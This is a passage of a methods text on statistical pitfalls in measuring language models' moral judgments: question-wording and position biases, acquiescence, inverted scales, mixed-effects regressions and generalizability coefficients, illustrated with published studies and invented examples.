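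A yes/no audit that balanced approve and oppose questions and both printed orders would show Sonnet 4.5 as badly biased and Luna as almost unbiased. With neutral letters as the answer options, however, Luna affirms about 71% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 about 52%.

The effect is large enough to reverse a comparison. Huang's averages imply that, with letters as answers, Luna approves the harmful course in 57% of cases when asked whether it approves, and opposes it in 85% when asked whether it opposes. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures are 53% and 51%. Asking only about approval would make Luna appear slightly more willing than Sonnet 4.5 to accept the harm, but averaging over both questions puts support at 36% for Luna and 51% for Sonnet 4.5.

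Luna's word term could be small because a pull towards the word "no" offsets its pull towards affirming. But Huang measured the pull towards affirming with other labels, and its size may differ when the labels are "yes" and "no".

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain than those for Luna. Many of its answers were unusable, which left fewer than half of the planned sets of matching prompts, and its letter results cover only 11 dilemmas. But the two models also differed when the labels were the digits 1 and 2, so the contrast is not specific to letters. The digit results cover all 18 dilemmas, and verdict attachment was −0.13 for Sonnet 4.5 and +0.38 for Luna.

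The contrast depends on how one reverses the question. Huang repeated the study on three configurations, rewriting whole questions as Cheung and colleagues had done, so that "yes" favoured the harmful course in one version and the moral rule in the other. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, while its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. Luna's +0.42 is therefore specific to the approve/oppose questions, and a balanced audit with rewritten questions would have shown a bias in Luna.

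In an earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer models, Huang concluded that verdict attachment was about zero in every frontier model. Results from the larger panel contradicted this. Besides Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini also showed attachment, both reaching +0.32 at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 stayed between −0.01 and +0.10, so the attachment is not common to all recent models, or even to all of OpenAI's.

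Position effects also differ between models. People taking written surveys tend to favour options near the top, whereas the Claude models in Huang's first panel favoured the last option. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change the model's choice, even when their order stayed the same. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. That conclusion is fair for studies that used a single format, but it goes too far if it implies that models have no stable preferences.

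### Where on the scale the bias appears

An average bias depends on the dilemmas as well as the model. A model that is certain an action is wrong will reject it in any format, so a set of easy dilemmas makes every model look unbiased. To separate the model's contribution from that of the dilemmas, Huang needed a measure of stance that did not use yes/no answers.

That measure comes from ratings. The models rated the acceptability of each course under 12 forms and of its alternative under another 12, which varied the length of the scale, its direction and the wording. The average difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is the stance θ. It typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, compared with a spread of at least 1.35 between dilemmas, so the ratings were fairly stable within each model. Huang then fitted

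$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility *m* is how far the form of the question shifts the model along its own scale, and *s* shows how sharply the model's verdicts follow its stance. Huang calls *s* decisiveness, although a small *s* makes a model decisive.

For a model with *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.2, the bias varies between dilemmas even though the susceptibility stays the same. When the model is torn (θ = 0), *p₊* is σ(−1) = 0.27 and *p₋* is σ(1) = 0.73, so the bias is −0.46. When it clearly favours the harmful course (θ = 0.8), *p₊* is 0.95 and *p₋* is 0.99, so the bias is only −0.04.

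The formula also shows that averaging over opposite questions removes the direction of the bias but still makes a strongly biased model look more undecided than it is. Suppose θ is 0.2 and *s* is 0.2. Without bias, both probabilities are σ(1) = 0.73, and the stance *z* is 0.46. With *m* = −0.4, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.95, and *z* falls to 0.22. If two models hold the same view and only one has the bias, their balanced averages will therefore differ.

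A bias near zero can have several causes. Bias is easiest to see when a model is close to undecided. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and its word susceptibility was still only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on three, and the fit attributes its near-zero average to two opposing biases, one towards the word "no" and one towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort was so decisive (*s* = 0.03) that its susceptibility is hard to estimate from these data. There is good evidence of robustness only for GPT-5.4 mini, and its interval still allows a modest bias.

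For most models, the fit adds little to the simple averages. *m* ranked the 23 configurations almost exactly as the raw pulls did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Huang also tested whether the fit could predict results for ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, and fixed the predictions before reading the yes/no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49; the predicted position term was −0.37 and the observed one −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate.

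Huang warns that θ has no common unit across models. Haiku 4.5 with an 8,000-token reasoning budget used the range from −0.80 to 0.55, while Gemini 3 Flash used nearly the full scale. A rating of 0.5 may therefore be extreme for one model and mild for another. Because *m* is in the same units as θ, a model with a larger *m* isn't necessarily more susceptible. The ratio *m*/*s* avoids this problem, since stretching the scale changes both numbers by the same factor, but it measures the bias relative to the model's decisiveness rather than the size of the bias alone.

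Some differences between models are too large to be a matter of units. On the "Rwanda" dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of 0.99, while the other 22 configurations all had negative stances, averaging −0.71. Gemini 3 Flash gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it chose the same course when answering in its own words. This is good evidence that it disagrees with the others about that dilemma.

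### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before the answer moved the largest apparent biases towards zero, by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning effort almost removed the position term (from −0.13 to −0.02) but had no clear effect on the word term. Some of the change may be due to the later date of the maximum-effort run.

OpenAI's models followed other patterns. In GPT-5.4 mini, the apparent bias rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort, then fell to 0.11 at high effort. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three levels, which looks as if effort had no effect, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22. More reasoning effort may leave a format effect in place or even increase it, so a researcher who compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't cannot assume that the first is free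 of such effects.

### Answers in the model's own words

Another approach is to omit the answer options. Huang told the models "You must decide. What would you do?" and had them state a single course of action in their own words. Two language models from different families then classified each reply as one course, the other, or neither. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and in all 159 disagreements, one assigned a course of action and the other chose "neither".

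Within a typical configuration, the choices also correlated with the rating-based stance at 0.87 across dilemmas, and equally well with the balanced yes/no stance. Agreement between such different methods suggests that each model has a fairly consistent ordering of the dilemmas, which a single yes/no question can hide. However, correlation does not measure differences in level, so two methods could rank the dilemmas alike while one shows more support for harm throughout.

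Using free text shifts some of the difficulty to classifying the replies. Huang checked 120 replies chosen for being hard to classify, without seeing the classifiers' decisions. When Huang and a classifier both saw a choice in a reply, they almost always agreed on what it was. But on whether the reply made a choice at all, Huang agreed with one classifier in 88% of cases and with the other in 78%. The high rate of clear choices is also partly due to the instruction to decide. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that many replies contain no verdict when the prompt doesn't demand one. Free text with this instruction therefore removes the influence of printed labels but still forces the model to choose.

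### Inverted scales

Rating scales allow an easier correction. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models under six instructions. Some instructions used numbers and others only words, and both kinds also appeared in reverse order, so that 7 could mean "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The models responded to each statement ten times under each instruction, reasoning before they answered. Marraffini and colleagues then recoded the answers and averaged them all. The answers differed significantly between instructions (p = 0.022), so using a single instruction would have been risky.

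To see why averaging works, suppose a model's true position is 6 and it tends to print a number one point too high. On the normal scale it answers 7. On the inverted scale, 6 corresponds to 2, so the model answers 3, which recodes to 8 − 3 = 5. The average is 6, so the errors cancel. The correction is incomplete near the ends of the scale. A model whose position is 7 cannot answer 8, so it scores 7 on the normal scale and 6 on the inverted one, for an average of 6.5.

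The method also makes meaningless answers look moderate. A model that always prints 7 gets scores of 7 and 1, which average to 4. Marraffini and colleagues guarded against this by discarding 5 of 30 measurements whose variance was too high. Falcon 7B, for example, averaged 3.89 on instrumental harm, close to the human average of 3.31, but with a standard deviation of 2.72 on a seven-point scale. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram, so models near it could have ended up on either side.

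Among the measurements Marraffini and colleagues kept, ten of 14 models scored significantly higher than people on impartial beneficence, and nine of 11 scored significantly lower on instrumental harm. As in Aksoy's study, the significance tests counted every repeated answer, so they overstate how certain we can be that the results hold for other statements. Marraffini and colleagues tried 90 new statements on nine models and found similar averages for most of them, but they defined similar as within one point, and several models differ from people by less than that. All the models are several generations old.

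Inverting the scale doesn't correct for a tendency to agree, because a model with that tendency will choose "strongly agree" whether that option is numbered 1 or 7. Agreement with any of the nine statements counts as utilitarian, so the tendency would raise both scores. It therefore cannot explain the overall pattern, in which instrumental harm was low, but it could still distort a comparison of two models on either score.

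### Acquiescence and reverse-worded items

Acquiescence bias is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in people. Braun looked for it in five models using questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. A neutral version offered two options ("Valid" or "Void"), and other versions asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees.

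Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The published counts do not support the conclusion about English. Braun compared the number of "no" answers under each wording with the number of times the model picked the second option, "Void", in the neutral version. This works for "Do you agree?", where "no" means void. Under "Do you disagree?", "no" means valid, so the comparison should be with the first option. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" only 1,390 times. Braun reports this as a 190% rise, but compared with the first option it is a fall of more than half.

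Treating the agree and disagree questions as a flip pair gives a different result for the 3,394 English questions. The bias is the share of "yes" answers to the agree question plus the share of "yes" answers to the disagree question, minus 1.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
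| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", as acquiescent people do, and GPT-4o has almost no lean. Cheung and colleagues found the opposite for most models on moral dilemmas. The models may have handled "disagree" badly, since Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" 92% of the time when the question used that word. Braun also used one wording per version and always printed "yes" first, so the lean could be towards the word "yes", the first position or the affirmative verdict.

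Earlier evidence is no clearer. Braun reports that Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found no consistent acquiescence in an older generation of models, but that study reworded questions into forms such as "wouldn't you agree", where "yes" is ambiguous. Luna's tendency to affirm both approval and opposition in Huang's study looks more like acquiescence, but it shrank when Huang rewrote the questions. Because the evidence points to biases in both directions, no standard correction for a tendency to say "no" or "yes" would be safe.

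Reverse-worded items are the traditional remedy in questionnaires. Agreement counts towards the trait on some items and against it on others. Suppose a model's true position on a seven-point scale is 4.5, and it agrees one point too readily. It answers 5.5 to an ordinary item and 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 to a perfectly reversed one. The reversed answer recodes to 3.5. The average of 5.5 and 3.5 is 4.5, the model's true position, and half their difference is the one-point tendency to agree. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would show a one-point gap between this model and another that holds the same view but has no such tendency.

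The correction requires the reversed item to be the opposite of the original. "Children need to learn respect for authority" and "Respect for authority harms children" are not opposites, because one can reject both. Adding "not" to the original gives a closer opposite but makes the item harder to read, and a model that overlooks the "not" will appear to agree with everything. Researchers should publish the scores for ordinary and reversed items separately, as well as their average, so readers can see whether two models differ in their views or in how readily they agree.

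## Estimating model differences with mixed-effects models

When researchers test every language model on every item with every prompt variant, each answer reflects all three influences. A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates how much each influence contributes. It is called mixed because it combines fixed and random effects.

### The equation

For the answer of model *m* to item *i* under prompt variant *p*, the regression uses the same sum as the crossed design, with the last two terms merged into a residual ε:

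$$Y_{mip} = \mu + M_m + I_i + P_p + (MI)_{mi} + (MP)_{mp} + (IP)_{ip} + \varepsilon_{mip}$$

Suppose *Y* is a rating of how wrong an act is.

| Term | Meaning in a moral comparison |
|---|---|
| μ | How severe the ratings are overall |
| *M* (model) | One model is harsher or milder than the others on everything |
| *I* (item) | All the models find some acts worse than others |
| *P* (prompt variant) | One wording makes every model harsher |
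| *MI* | One model is unusually harsh or mild about a particular act |
| *MP* | One wording affects some models more than others |
| *IP* | One wording changes the ratings of some acts more than others |
| ε (residual) | The three-way interaction and the noise of a single call |

Huang's "Rwanda" dilemma, where Gemini 3 Flash alone favoured the harmful course, is an example of a large *MI* term.

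The regression adds an assumption to this sum. The values of each random term come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the regression estimates the variance of that distribution. If all the terms are random and independent, the variance of a single answer is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_{MI} + \sigma^2_{MP} + \sigma^2_{IP} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon$$

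Each part is a variance component. Dividing it by the total gives the share of the variance that comes from that source.

### Yes/no answers and ratings

A sum of this kind can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it cannot be a probability. For yes/no answers, researchers therefore apply the sum to the log-odds, or logit, of a "yes":

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(Y=1)}{1-\Pr(Y=1)} = \eta_{mip}, \qquad \eta_{mip} = \mu + M_m + I_i + P_p + (MI)_{mi} + (MP)_{mp} + (IP)_{ip}$$

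A logit of 0 is a probability of 50%, 1 is 73% and 3 is 95%. The formula has no residual term because the probability already determines how much yes/no answers vary. To compute shares of variance, statisticians put the residual back by treating the model as answering "yes" whenever η plus random noise is above zero. To match the formula, this noise must follow a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is fixed at π²/3 ≈ 3.29.

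Ratings need a cumulative link, because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The regression places thresholds κ along the logit scale and estimates the probability that a rating is at or below each point *k*:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y_{mip} \le k) = \kappa_k - \eta_{mip}$$

If the threshold between 1 and 2 is at −0.5, an answer with η = 0 has a 38% chance of being 1 or lower, and an answer with η = 1 has an 18% chance. The regression assumes that all the models share the same thresholds, so a model that avoids the ends of the scale violates this assumption even if its views match the others'.

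In the statistical language R, the yes/no version with every term random is

```
yes ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | item) + (1 | prompt)
        + (1 | model:item) + (1 | model:prompt) + (1 | item:prompt)
```

The term `(1 | item)` gives each item its own random intercept, and `(1 | model:item)` does the same for each model-item pair. To compare particular models, researchers replace `1 + (1 | model)` with `model`, which treats model as a fixed effect. The function `glmer` fits the version for yes/no judgments, and `clmm` fits the version for ratings.

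### A small share for the model

In the following invented example, several models say whether they approve of the harmful option in a set of dilemmas. The main effect of the prompt and the interaction between prompt and item are both zero.

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Item | 1.2 | 1.44 | 24% |
| Model × item | 0.9 | 0.81 | 14% |
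| Model × prompt | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Residual | 1.81 | 3.29 | 55% |
| Total | | 5.95 | 100% |

The model share of 4% describes only differences in the models' overall level, so the choice of model can still matter for individual items. Even when two models have exactly the same level, the gap between them on a single item has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.81) ≈ 1.27 logits. The gap is larger than that on about a third of the items. Near the middle of the scale, a gap of 1.27 logits means 65% approval from one model and 35% from the other. On about one item in twenty, the difference is at least 78% against 22%. These gaps cancel in the average because they go in both directions, but they still affect the answer a user gets about a single dilemma.

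Most of the total variance comes from the items and the residual rather than from differences between models. The three components that involve the models add up to 1.22, and two thirds of that is model × item interaction. We can't tell from the variance alone whether such an interaction reflects a moral difference or a faulty item.

The shares also depend on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When a model chooses between two one-word answers, its log-odds are inversely proportional to the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would therefore double every standard deviation in the example except the residual's. The model share would rise from 4% to 7%, model × item would rise from 14% to 23%, and the residual would fall from 55% to 24%, even though no model would rank the dilemmas differently. Shares from studies that used different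 temperatures are therefore not comparable. At temperature 0, a model's repeated answers to the same dilemma hardly vary, so a logistic regression has almost no chance variation to measure the other effects against.

### Items as a sample

Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised researchers who tested a few words and then made claims about language in general, using statistics that accounted for variation among participants but not among words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, showed that ignoring variation among stimuli produces too many false positives in social psychology. They recommended regressions with random effects for both participants and stimuli.

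Comparisons of language models have the same problem with dilemmas. Suppose two models answer 20 dilemmas 100 times each, under one prompt, and differ by 0.4 logits on average. Noise from single calls gives this difference a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the dilemmas are a sample and the model × item standard deviation is 0.9, the choice of dilemmas adds a standard error of √(2 × 0.81/20) ≈ 0.28. This widens the interval to about −0.18 to 0.98, so another sample of 20 dilemmas could well favour the other model.

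Adding `(1 | item)` to the formula treats the items as random but still gives the narrow interval. Both models answered the same dilemmas, so the items' main effects cancel in the difference between the models. The uncertainty comes from the model × item interaction, which this formula omits.

*TRIAGE* (2024), which tests models' decisions in simulated mass-casualty emergencies, includes the necessary term. Each model answered every question nine times, under three types of prompt crossed with three variations in syntax. The formula was

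```
correct_answer ~ model * prompt_type + (1 + model | question_id) + (1 | syntax)
```

The term `(1 + model | question_id)` lets the differences between models vary from question to question, which is the model × item interaction in another notation. The treatment of syntax is weaker because three syntax levels are too few to estimate a variance well. The formula also has no model × syntax interaction, so it cannot show whether a change in syntax affects one model more than another.

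Treating items as fixed is legitimate if the claim is only about those items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but the same distinction applies to how often a model approves of the harmful course.

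A model's approval rate on a specific set of dilemmas needs a different error bar from its approval rate on dilemmas like them. If a model always approves in ten dilemmas and never in ten others, its approval rate on those 20 is exactly 50% every time the test is repeated. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of their number, gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is reasonable for the model's approval rate on similar dilemmas, but far too large for its rate on these 20.

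Keller and colleagues compared methods for estimating accuracy on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, mixed-effects regression gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and simple averages gave the widest. Two models could also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

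The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, including that item effects follow a single normal distribution. Sets of moral items can easily violate this assumption, because combining obvious wrongs with real dilemmas produces two clusters of item effects. Researchers can add a fixed effect for item type, but the types have to match what is difficult for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST reports only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty that the regression estimated from the models' answers. Moral labels may do no better, since many newer models have firm preferences on the scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues classed as ambiguous.

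Variance components can also distinguish sets of questions with the same average score. The models scored about 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from one question to the next. Similarly, an approval rate of 50% could mean that a model's answers vary on every dilemma or that it consistently approves in half of them.

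### Few models and related models

Fixed effects suit comparisons of named models, and random effects suit claims about language models in general, such as how much they differ in overall readiness to accept harm. But studies rarely include enough models to estimate the variance between them well. If five independent models give an estimated standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 1.44, even if each model's level is known exactly. In the invented example, the models' share of the variance could then be anywhere from 2% to 27%. With 22 models and the same estimated standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.38 to 0.71.

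Those figures assume that the models are independent draws, but models from one company are not independent, because they often share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model. Sauter and Schirmer regressed the models' average answers to rewritten dilemmas on their answers to the originals, with each of the 22 models as one data point. But three of those models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zephyr and OpenHermes, are fine-tunings of the same Mistral model.

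On the 108 scenarios that have all three kinds of rewriting, the published average probability of breaking the moral rule in the original version was 0.29 for OpenAI's models and 0.47 for DeepSeek's, with the other four families in between. A rough calculation from the six families' averages and spreads attributes about a third of the variance between models to differences between families. The 22 models would then estimate the average over all models about as precisely as 12 independent models.

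A random effect for the company, with models nested inside it, accounts for the dependence between models from the same company. *AI Cartography* (2026) decomposes the variance of capability benchmark scores using separate terms for a model's architecture and its contributor. With only five or six companies, however, the variance between companies is as hard to estimate as the variance between five or six models.

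### Moral ratings from discussion groups

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*) used cumulative link regressions to test whether language models accept more harm for the greater good after a discussion. Two or three copies of the same model discussed a dilemma for six rounds, and each copy then privately rated how acceptable the harmful action was, from 1 to 7. Single copies rated the same dilemmas without discussion. The six models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ).

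The main regression pooled all six:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y_{ij} \le k) = \kappa_k - \beta\,\text{Group}_j + b_{0,i} + b_{1,i}\,\text{Rep}_j$$

Group is 1 after a discussion and 0 otherwise, *b₀* is the random intercept for dilemma *i*, and *b₁* lets each dilemma's ratings rise or fall with the repetition number. The estimated β was 0.31 (standard error 0.046). If 30% of a dilemma's solitary ratings were 5 or higher, this effect would raise the share to about 37% after a discussion. The shift came from personal dilemmas, such as pushing somebody to their death to save five others, where β was 0.59. Impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, showed no significant change.

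The formula has no term for the language model, so its standard error doesn't reflect how much the effect differs between models. Estimated separately for each model, the effect ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. Weighting the six models equally gives an average of 0.94, with a standard error of 0.17 (almost four times the pooled one) and a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 1.38. This still supports a general effect, although three of the six models come from one team. The effect in any particular new model is much less certain and could plausibly be zero or about 2 logits.

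The average of the separate estimates is also higher than either pooled figure. One likely reason is that leaving a real source of variation out of a logistic regression pulls the other coefficients towards zero. The formula has no term for the conversation, although copies that have just moved towards a shared judgment by talking to each other don't provide independent ratings. The slope for repetition is hard to interpret because independent calls have no meaningful order.

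A pooled effect is even less informative for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. For impartial beneficence, the contrast between group and solitary ratings was −5.36 for Llama 3.3 and 0.12 for Qwen3, and it was negative for five of the six models. Keshmirian and colleagues nevertheless report a significant pooled increase. Either the table and the text use opposite signs, or the pooled effect runs in the opposite direction from the effects in most of the models.

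A further analysis compared the ratings each model gave alone on 32 personal dilemmas. QwQ accepted harm the most, with an average rating of 3.56, and GPT-4.1 the least, with 2.66. The standard errors of the 15 pairwise differences between models ranged from 0.083 to 0.088 logits. Keshmirian and colleagues describe the random part of this regression as an item slope in one sentence and an item intercept in the next, so it is unclear whether the regression includes a model × item term.

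The size of the standard errors suggests that it doesn't. With 32 dilemmas, the interaction alone contributes a standard error of σ_MI × √(2/32), or a quarter of its standard deviation. For the total to stay near 0.085, the standard deviation of the interaction could be at most 0.34. If it were 0.9, as in the invented example, the standard errors would be about 0.24. QwQ's lead of at least 1.1 logits over every other model would still be significant. GPT-4.1's gaps to Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which are between 0.42 and 0.51, would be about two standard errors or less, too small to be significant after correcting for 15 comparisons.

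### People answering the same dilemmas

In a survey by Sauter and Schirmer, 132 people chose between two actions in 20 scenarios. Each person saw one version of each scenario: the original, or one that stressed the consequences, described the suffering vividly, or put somebody close to the reader in danger. The logistic regression had a fixed effect for the version and crossed random effects for people and scenarios, which allowed the general tendency of the answers to differ from person to person and from scenario to scenario.

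The standard deviation was 0.55 between people and 1.25 between scenarios. With a residual variance of 3.29, people account for 6% of the total variance and scenarios for 30%. People therefore account for much less of the variance than scenarios, as models did in the invented example. But the regression has no person × scenario term, so the residual includes any disagreement between people about particular scenarios.

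Putting somebody close to the reader in danger raised the log-odds of breaking the rule by 0.68, with a standard error of 0.13. For an average person and an average scenario, the regression estimates a probability of 61% in the original version and 75% in the rewritten one. The raw averages were 57% and 69%. Both pairs are correct, but the raw figures average over people and scenarios with very different log-odds, which pulls the probabilities towards 50%. Comparing a regression estimate for people with raw percentages for language models would therefore produce a difference that comes partly from this averaging.

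The regression also assumes that each kind of rewriting has the same effect in every scenario. Sauter and Schirmer ran a second test that treated the shift in each of the 20 scenarios as one observation. For the version with somebody close, the published effect size implies a *t* of about 3.4, compared with a *z* of 5.1 in the regression. For the version that stressed consequences, the two tests nearly agree, at 3.5 and 3.4. This pattern would arise if the effect of closeness varied considerably between scenarios. All the effects remain significant, but the regression overstates the certainty of the largest one.

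Sauter and Schirmer averaged each language model's answers and computed bootstrap intervals, rather than fitting the same regression to the 22 models. The study therefore doesn't provide an estimate of the variance between models to compare with the variance between people.

### Items on which every model agrees

Items with an obvious answer contain little information about differences between models, a problem statisticians call a ceiling or floor effect. Suppose one model has a log-odds of −3 for approving an act and another has −6, which correspond to probabilities of 4.7% and 0.25%. In ten calls, the first model has a 62% chance of never approving, and the second has a 98% chance. Their data will often be identical even though the models are 3 logits apart. If every answer to an item is the same, the item's log-odds have no finite estimate from its own data, and a mixed-effects regression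 can produce one only by assuming that the item resembles the others.

A set with many such items makes models look alike. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, with reasoning off or minimal ("instant") and with light reasoning ("thinking"). Each model gave three verdicts per scenario in each mode, and Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

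$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled among the scenarios. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.781 in instant mode and 0.789 in thinking mode, which suggests that the models agree well and that reasoning makes no difference.

In instant mode, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios and split on 21, including ticking-bomb torture and gene editing of embryos. Five models form ten pairs, and an average of 5.4 pairs agreed on each disputed scenario, so about 97 of the 1,000 pairwise comparisons across all scenarios were disagreements. Adding another hundred obvious scenarios would raise the average agreement between pairs without changing any model's verdict on the hard ones.

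Alpha was 0.08 in instant mode on the disputed scenarios alone. Madur points out that alpha is 1 on the other 79 because of how the scenarios were divided, but the division also largely explains the low value. When five models are not unanimous, at most six of the ten pairs can agree, so alpha on such a set cannot rise much above 0.2. "Near chance" makes the disagreement sound greater than it was, since an average of 5.4 agreeing pairs per scenario means that about 15 of the 21 splits had a single dissenter.

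With thinking on, alpha on the disputed scenarios rose to 0.23 and the number of agreeing pairs rose to 6.7, but one model now dissented on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous. The interval for the rise in alpha includes zero. Madur selected the disputed scenarios because the models had disagreed on them once, so any second measurement would probably find less disagreement. A second run in instant mode would show the size of this effect.

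Alpha also doesn't show which models changed. Between the two modes, the majority verdict changed on one scenario in 100 each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, six for GPT-5.5, eight for DeepSeek-V3.1 and nine for Qwen3.5. The models also used different amounts of reasoning, from an average of 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so "thinking" was not the same treatment for each model.

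A mixed-effects regression could use all 100 scenarios without grouping them by their results. It would estimate the model × item variance separately for each mode, and a smaller variance in thinking mode would mean that the models had converged on particular scenarios. These variances would be hard to estimate from the current data because 79 scenarios were unanimous in instant mode and Madur ran three of the five models at temperature 0. Adding more dilemmas that divide the models, and repeating calls at a temperature above zero, would make them easier to estimate.

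## How many items and prompts a reliable comparison needs

Variance components describe single answers, but researchers usually compare models by their averages over many answers. With generalizability theory, they can use the components from one study to calculate how well a test with any other number of items and prompts would tell the models apart. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam developed the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard handbook.

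### From components to coefficients

In this theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores should tell apart, which here is the language models. The universe of admissible observations contains every combination of item and prompt variant that the researcher would accept as a measurement, such as any short scene of disloyalty under any equivalent instruction. A model's universe score is its average over that universe. Researchers can't observe this score, so they need to know how close an average over a few items and prompts comes to it.

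A generalizability study, or G-study, collects answers in a crossed design and estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates in a formula to project how reliable designs with other numbers of items and prompts would be, without collecting new data.

Suppose every model answers the same *n_I* items under the same *n_P* prompt variants, once per combination. Effects common to all the models cancel in a comparison of their averages, so only the residual and the interactions that involve the model count as error. Averaging independent effects divides their variance by their number, so the relative error variance is

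$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{MI}}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MP}}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_I n_P}$$

The relative generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance between the models' observed averages that comes from their universe scores:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

The other effects matter when the claim is about the level of a score, or when the models answered different items. Six unusually grave scenes raise every model's average rating, which leaves the order of the models alone but makes each of them look severe. The absolute error variance therefore includes these effects, and the absolute coefficient Φ uses it in place of the relative error:

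$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_I}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma^2_P}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IP}}{n_I n_P}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

### Six items or sixty

In this invented example, a G-study of ratings of disloyal acts gives the following components.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.20 |
| Model × item | 0.30 |
| Model × prompt | 0.10 |
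| Residual | 0.60 |
| Item | 0.80 |
| Prompt | 0.05 |
| Item × prompt | 0.10 |

One scale in the MFQ-2 has six items. With six items and one prompt, the relative error is 0.30/6 + 0.10/1 + 0.60/6 = 0.25, and the coefficient is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.25) = 0.44. The same calculation gives the coefficients for the other designs.

| Design | Relative coefficient | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 items, 1 prompt | 0.44 | 0.31 |
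| 60 items, 1 prompt | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 6 items, 10 prompts | 0.74 | 0.49 |
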